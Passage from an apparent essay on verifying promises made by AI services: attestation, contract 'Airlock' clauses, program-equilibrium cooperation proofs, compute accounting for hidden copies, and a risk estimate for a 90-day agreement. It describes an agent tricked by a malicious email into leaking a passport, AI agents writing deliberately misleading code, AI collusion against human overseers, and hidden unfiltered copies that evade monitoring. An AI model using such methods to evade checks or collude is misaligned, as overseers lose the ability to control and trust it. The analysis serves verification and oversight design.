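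In an illustrative session, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. Later it reads a malicious email and tries to send the passport to a stranger. Neither action happens because the agent can't prove that either is allowed. This works even though the Airlock doesn't detect the conflict of interest or the trick in the email. A term about actions is the easiest to back because the agent's motives make no difference.

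The Airlock can't force the agency to arrange the trip, so the contract makes payment depend on the result. The Airlock holds 300 euros and pays the agency once the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass first, the family gets a refund, though it may still end up without a trip. The client in the 90-day agreement could likewise make payment depend on prompt answers.

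Code can check a term about good faith only after it is replaced with a different term. The travel contract names an AI model and a prompt instead of requiring "a suitable hotel", and the rating that the model records counts as the truth. Similarly, "the AI will not mislead the client" could become "a named model with a published prompt reviews every message and blocks those it marks as misleading". Attestation can support the new term, but somebody still has to test how often the reviewing model is wrong. Ciliberto and colleagues warn, for example, that a hotel could write its description to win a good rating.

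They prove that the clauses hold whatever the agent does, provided that the proof checker is sound, the contract describes everything the tools can do, and the Airlock runs as written. They haven't yet measured how well the system works in practice. They write that anyone may host an Airlock, because the parties check what runs and not who runs it. But the forged reports of the last two years show that the host's identity matters if the host can reach the hardware.

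### When both sides can read each other's code

So far only the client checks anything. Game theorists have studied what happens when two parties can each read the other's program before acting, and some people take their results as a reason to expect AI systems to cooperate with each other.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, imagines two programmers who each decide whether to share private resources, such as disk space. Sharing is cooperating and refusing is defecting. With commonly used numbers, each programmer's score is:

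| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does. It earns 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two programmers who play once and choose separately therefore both defect and get 1 each, though they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Now suppose each programmer submits a program that can read the other's program. Tennenholtz proposes a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both programmers submit it, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each programmer gets 3. If one programmer submits anything else, the texts differ, the other's program defects, and the one who switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching alone, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

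A client that deals only with a machine whose measurement is on an approved list applies nearly the same test, using a hash instead of the full text. This test has the same weakness, because a harmless update changes the measurement, just as a harmless edit to one program ends the cooperation.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced the comparison of program texts with a proof about behavior. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a program of this type called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DUPOC searches for a proof, up to a maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates. Otherwise it defects, so no other program can exploit it.

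Two DUPOCs cooperate with each other if the maximum proof length is large enough. They seem bound to wait for each other forever, and when Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty, around 95 percent guessed that both would defect. Let X be the statement that both cooperate. The proof system can prove that if X has a short proof, then X is true, because such a proof would make both programs cooperate. By a version of Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this can also prove X, so both programs find a proof of X and cooperate.

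Readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. By the same reasoning, two programs that each cooperate unless they find a proof that the other will defect end up defecting against each other, even though their rule sounds friendlier. It also remains an equilibrium for both programmers to defect whatever they read.

These results depend on several assumptions that attestation does not satisfy:

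- **Each side sees the other's true decision procedure.** Critch and colleagues assume full visibility. A report contains a hash, and the company publishes only the filter. Even with the model's weights, nobody knows how to prove whether a large network will cooperate.
- **The program acts as soon as the other side has read it.** The agreement lasts 90 days and allows updates. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists changes made after inspection among the problems for program equilibrium.
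- **The program's output is the player's whole move.** The company can also switch off the machine or run a second copy.
- **Both players are programs.** The client is not.

AI models might remove the need for proofs by reading code and predicting what it will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this with 239 programs that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They asked models whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers removed comments and descriptive class names, and 84 percent when they scrambled all the names. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. Newer models would probably do better, but their predictions could still be wrong.

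They also had AI agents write programs for repeated games, and each agent could see its opponent's previous program. Agents told to deceive sometimes wrote code designed to mislead its reader. In a simulation where the more successful strategies spread, both cooperative and deceptive agents could take over the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, agents that simply maximized their own score displaced both. The experiments gave every agent a perfect view of the other's code, which is more than an attestation report provides.

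The client doesn't always want AI systems to cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) models programs that get only partial information about each other. In its prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation, which in this setting represents collusion against human overseers. If the security firm uses an AI to inspect the service, the service's AI should not be able to inspect the firm's.

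### Copies that no report mentions

An attested virtual machine is no evidence about a second one on the same host. In Gloria Z's example of a data center with 10,000 chips, the 100 hidden ones, at 10^15 operations a second each, perform 10^17 operations a second together. To reach the proposed treaty's limit of 10^24 they need

10^24 / 10^17 = 10^7 seconds ≈ 116 days

which is longer than the 90-day agreement, but 129 hidden chips would get there in 90 days. The calculation assumes that the chips always run at full speed. At 40 percent of full speed, the 100 chips would need about 289 days.

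Inspectors can try to show that too little computing power is left over for a violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this compute accounting. The data center keeps a register of what its chips do, and the inspectors check it. Over 90 days, 10,000 chips provide 21.6 million chip-hours. The violation needs about 278,000 of them, or 1.3 percent, so the inspectors have to account for nearly 99 percent of the chips' time to rule it out.

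They can combine several kinds of evidence:

- **Recomputation.** Inspectors rerun randomly chosen jobs from the register in a data center that both sides trust. If 1.3 percent of the jobs are false, about 230 random choices give a 95 percent chance of finding one. This can't reveal work on chips that nobody declared.
- **Power records.** Training and everyday use of a model draw power in different patterns, so a meter may reveal secret training. A second copy that answers messages looks much like the first. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) concerns finer measurements, of the current that supplies the graphics processors.
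- **Network records.** *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that taps a cluster's connections and processes the traffic for later checks. Undeclared computers are outside its scope.
- **Chip counts.** *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests inspections, suppliers' records and satellite images to find hidden data centers. Developers who spread training over many small sites make this harder.

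Gloria Z adds that inspectors can have a chip run a quick calculation on a model that should be in its memory. A chip that holds something else can't finish in time. A cheating operator would have to make all these records agree, which is harder than falsifying one. Still, she lists a tight limit on hidden computing among the unsolved problems. Ansari rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI systems in use and finds none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the system itself.

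Compute accounting is a poor way to check the promise to filter and log, because sending unfiltered messages takes little computing power compared with training a large model. If a second copy of the AI fits on one server with eight chips, it uses 0.08 percent of the 10,000 chips, too little for even very good accounting to detect. A network tap at the guarded data center would help more, because the firm could compare the outgoing traffic with the log. To find copies elsewhere, the client would have to inspect all the company's servers. Changing the promise from "every outgoing message" to "every message the client accepts from the service" would be much easier, because the client can enforce the new promise by rejecting messages without a valid signature.

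### The clauses

Most of the earlier safeguards work only if the agreement specifies who has to act and when.

| Clause | Possible wording for the 90-day agreement |
|---|---|
| Approved versions | The client relies only on versions on the firm's list, which starts with filter 137. Only the firm may add a version. Removals take effect at once. |
| Check interval | Certificates last one hour. The firm also checks at random times, every ten minutes on average. |
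| Failed check | If the machine doesn't answer, the firm keeps trying until the certificate lapses. If the machine returns an unapproved measurement, the firm revokes the certificate and the company forfeits a deposit. |
| New hardware flaw | If the firm cannot rule out forgery within a day, reliance ends until the service moves to unaffected hardware. |
| Expiry | All reliance ends on day 90. Renewal requires a new review of the code, the hardware and the AI's abilities. |

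The deposit matters because detecting a violation doesn't by itself penalize the company. Suppose the company could gain $10,000 by running an altered filter for five minutes. Randomly timed checks averaging one every ten minutes would catch it about 39 percent of the time, so cheating loses money on average only if the deposit exceeds $10,000 / 0.39, or roughly $26,000. A third party should hold the money, since the company could otherwise refuse to pay.

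The hardware clause should apply from the day the company learns of a flaw, which may be months before the flaw is made public. If a secrecy agreement prevents the company from explaining the flaw, the company can still suspend the service or switch to another vendor's machines. The clause should also let the client treat earlier work as unverified, back to the first day the company could have forged a report.

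Some premises will remain unproven when the parties sign. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend recording each one with the evidence for it, the party responsible for it, and the agreed response if it fails. In the example, the company could be responsible for outside copies, the data center for physical access, and the firm for the list. The client would knowingly accept the risk of an undiscovered flaw in the chips.

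A commitment that nobody can undo is dangerous too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that binding commitments by AI systems can leave people without recourse and make extortion easier. The client should be able to end the agreement at any time, at a known cost.

### What the AI could verify about the humans

An agreement with a very capable AI might include promises to the AI. For example, the company might promise not to change the AI's weights for 90 days. The AI, or somebody who represents it, would then want evidence too, showing that the company is keeping its promise.

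The AI can check software the same way the firm does. If the payment program runs in a TEE, the AI can verify its attestation report and know the rule for releasing the money. The travel contract protects the agency in this way, since the family cannot withhold the fee once the agent has proved that the work is complete.

The AI has a much harder time checking what people do with the machine it runs on, because all its information from outside arrives through the host. It can verify a signature on a message, but it can't tell whether the host is holding back other messages. Without an outside counter, it can't tell whether somebody has restored it from an old copy. From inside a virtual machine, it also can't tell whether the company has made and changed another copy of it. A promise never to switch the AI off has the same weakness as the company's promise to answer on time.

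Attestation cannot measure people. Critch and colleagues propose the closest substitute, a "cooperative affidavit" between two institutions. Representatives of each inspect the other's policies, culture and staff, and attach their findings to a signed statement that both will cooperate. The statement works if each institution already has a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will. Each then has the assurance it needs, as two DUPOCs do. Critch and colleagues advise institutions to adopt such a policy before opening themselves to inspection, because a policy of cooperating until they find a reason not to can lead both to defect.

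People can inspect an AI's code far better than the AI can inspect them. The AI could read an affidavit from the company, but it would have to trust the inspectors, and new managers or a government order could change the company's policy the next day. Promises to an AI therefore need outside support, such as a deposit, a court, or an independent organization that holds a copy of the original weights.

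### Judging the 90-day agreement

The client can estimate how likely each of the five premises is to fail and add the probabilities. By the union bound, the chance that at least one premise fails is no greater than this sum. Suppose the client has everything it asked for: a guarded data center, processors from two vendors, a proof of the sending program, hourly certificates and the firm's list. Suppose also that the AI is no better than the firm's staff at finding flaws, and that the promise still covers every outgoing message.

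All the figures below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Each premise has a chance of being false from the start, and each day it has a further chance of failing.

| Premise | False on day one | Added per day | One day | 90 days | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest root of trust | 1% | 0.02% | 1.02% | 2.8% | 74% |
| Coverage | 1% | 0.01% | 1.01% | 1.9% | 37.5% |
| Behavior | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.51% | 1.4% | 37% |
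| Persistence | 0% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.9% | 36.5% |
| No outside copies | 4% | 0.05% | 4.05% | 8.5% | Over 100% |
| **Total** | **6.5%** | **0.10%** | **6.6%** | **15.5%** | **Over 100%** |

Whether 15.5 percent doubt is acceptable depends on how much the service is worth and how much a broken promise would cost. If the service is worth $10,000 to the client and a broken promise would cost the client $100,000, the client should accept up to 10 percent doubt. If the ratio of worth to cost is the same for both periods, the client can accept a one-day agreement but not a 90-day one.

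Doubt about outside copies accounts for more than half of the 90-day total. Halving that doubt would lower the total by 4.25 points, while perfect chips would lower it by only 2.8. If the client changes the promise to cover only the messages it accepts, it can drop the premise about outside copies. The total then falls to 7 percent, and the client can sign for 90 days.

If the company keeps the server in its own building, the hardware is the main source of doubt. Suppose the root of trust then has a 20 percent chance of being worthless from the start. Even with the narrower promise, the total doubt is 26 percent for 90 days and about 22 percent for one day. A shorter agreement hardly helps, because most of the doubt is there on day one. The same is true if the AI is more capable than its verifiers. If there is a 10 percent chance that it can already forge reports, the total doubt with the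 narrower promise is 16 percent for 90 days and 11.6 percent for one day, so the client should refuse both agreements or risk less.

Over ten years, the bound is useless even with the guarded data center and the narrower promise. If the client assumes that failures are independent and nobody repairs anything, a rough estimate of the probability that all four remaining premises still hold is about 16 percent, which is far too low.

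The client could instead sign about forty consecutive 90-day agreements. Before each one, the firm would review the code again, replace outdated hardware and reconsider what the AI can do. The client would have no assurance at the start about the tenth year, but it wouldn't need any as long as it could leave. If the agreement gave the AI control that people could not take back, such as control of a country's power grid, they would need assurance about all ten years on the first day, and attestation could not provide it.
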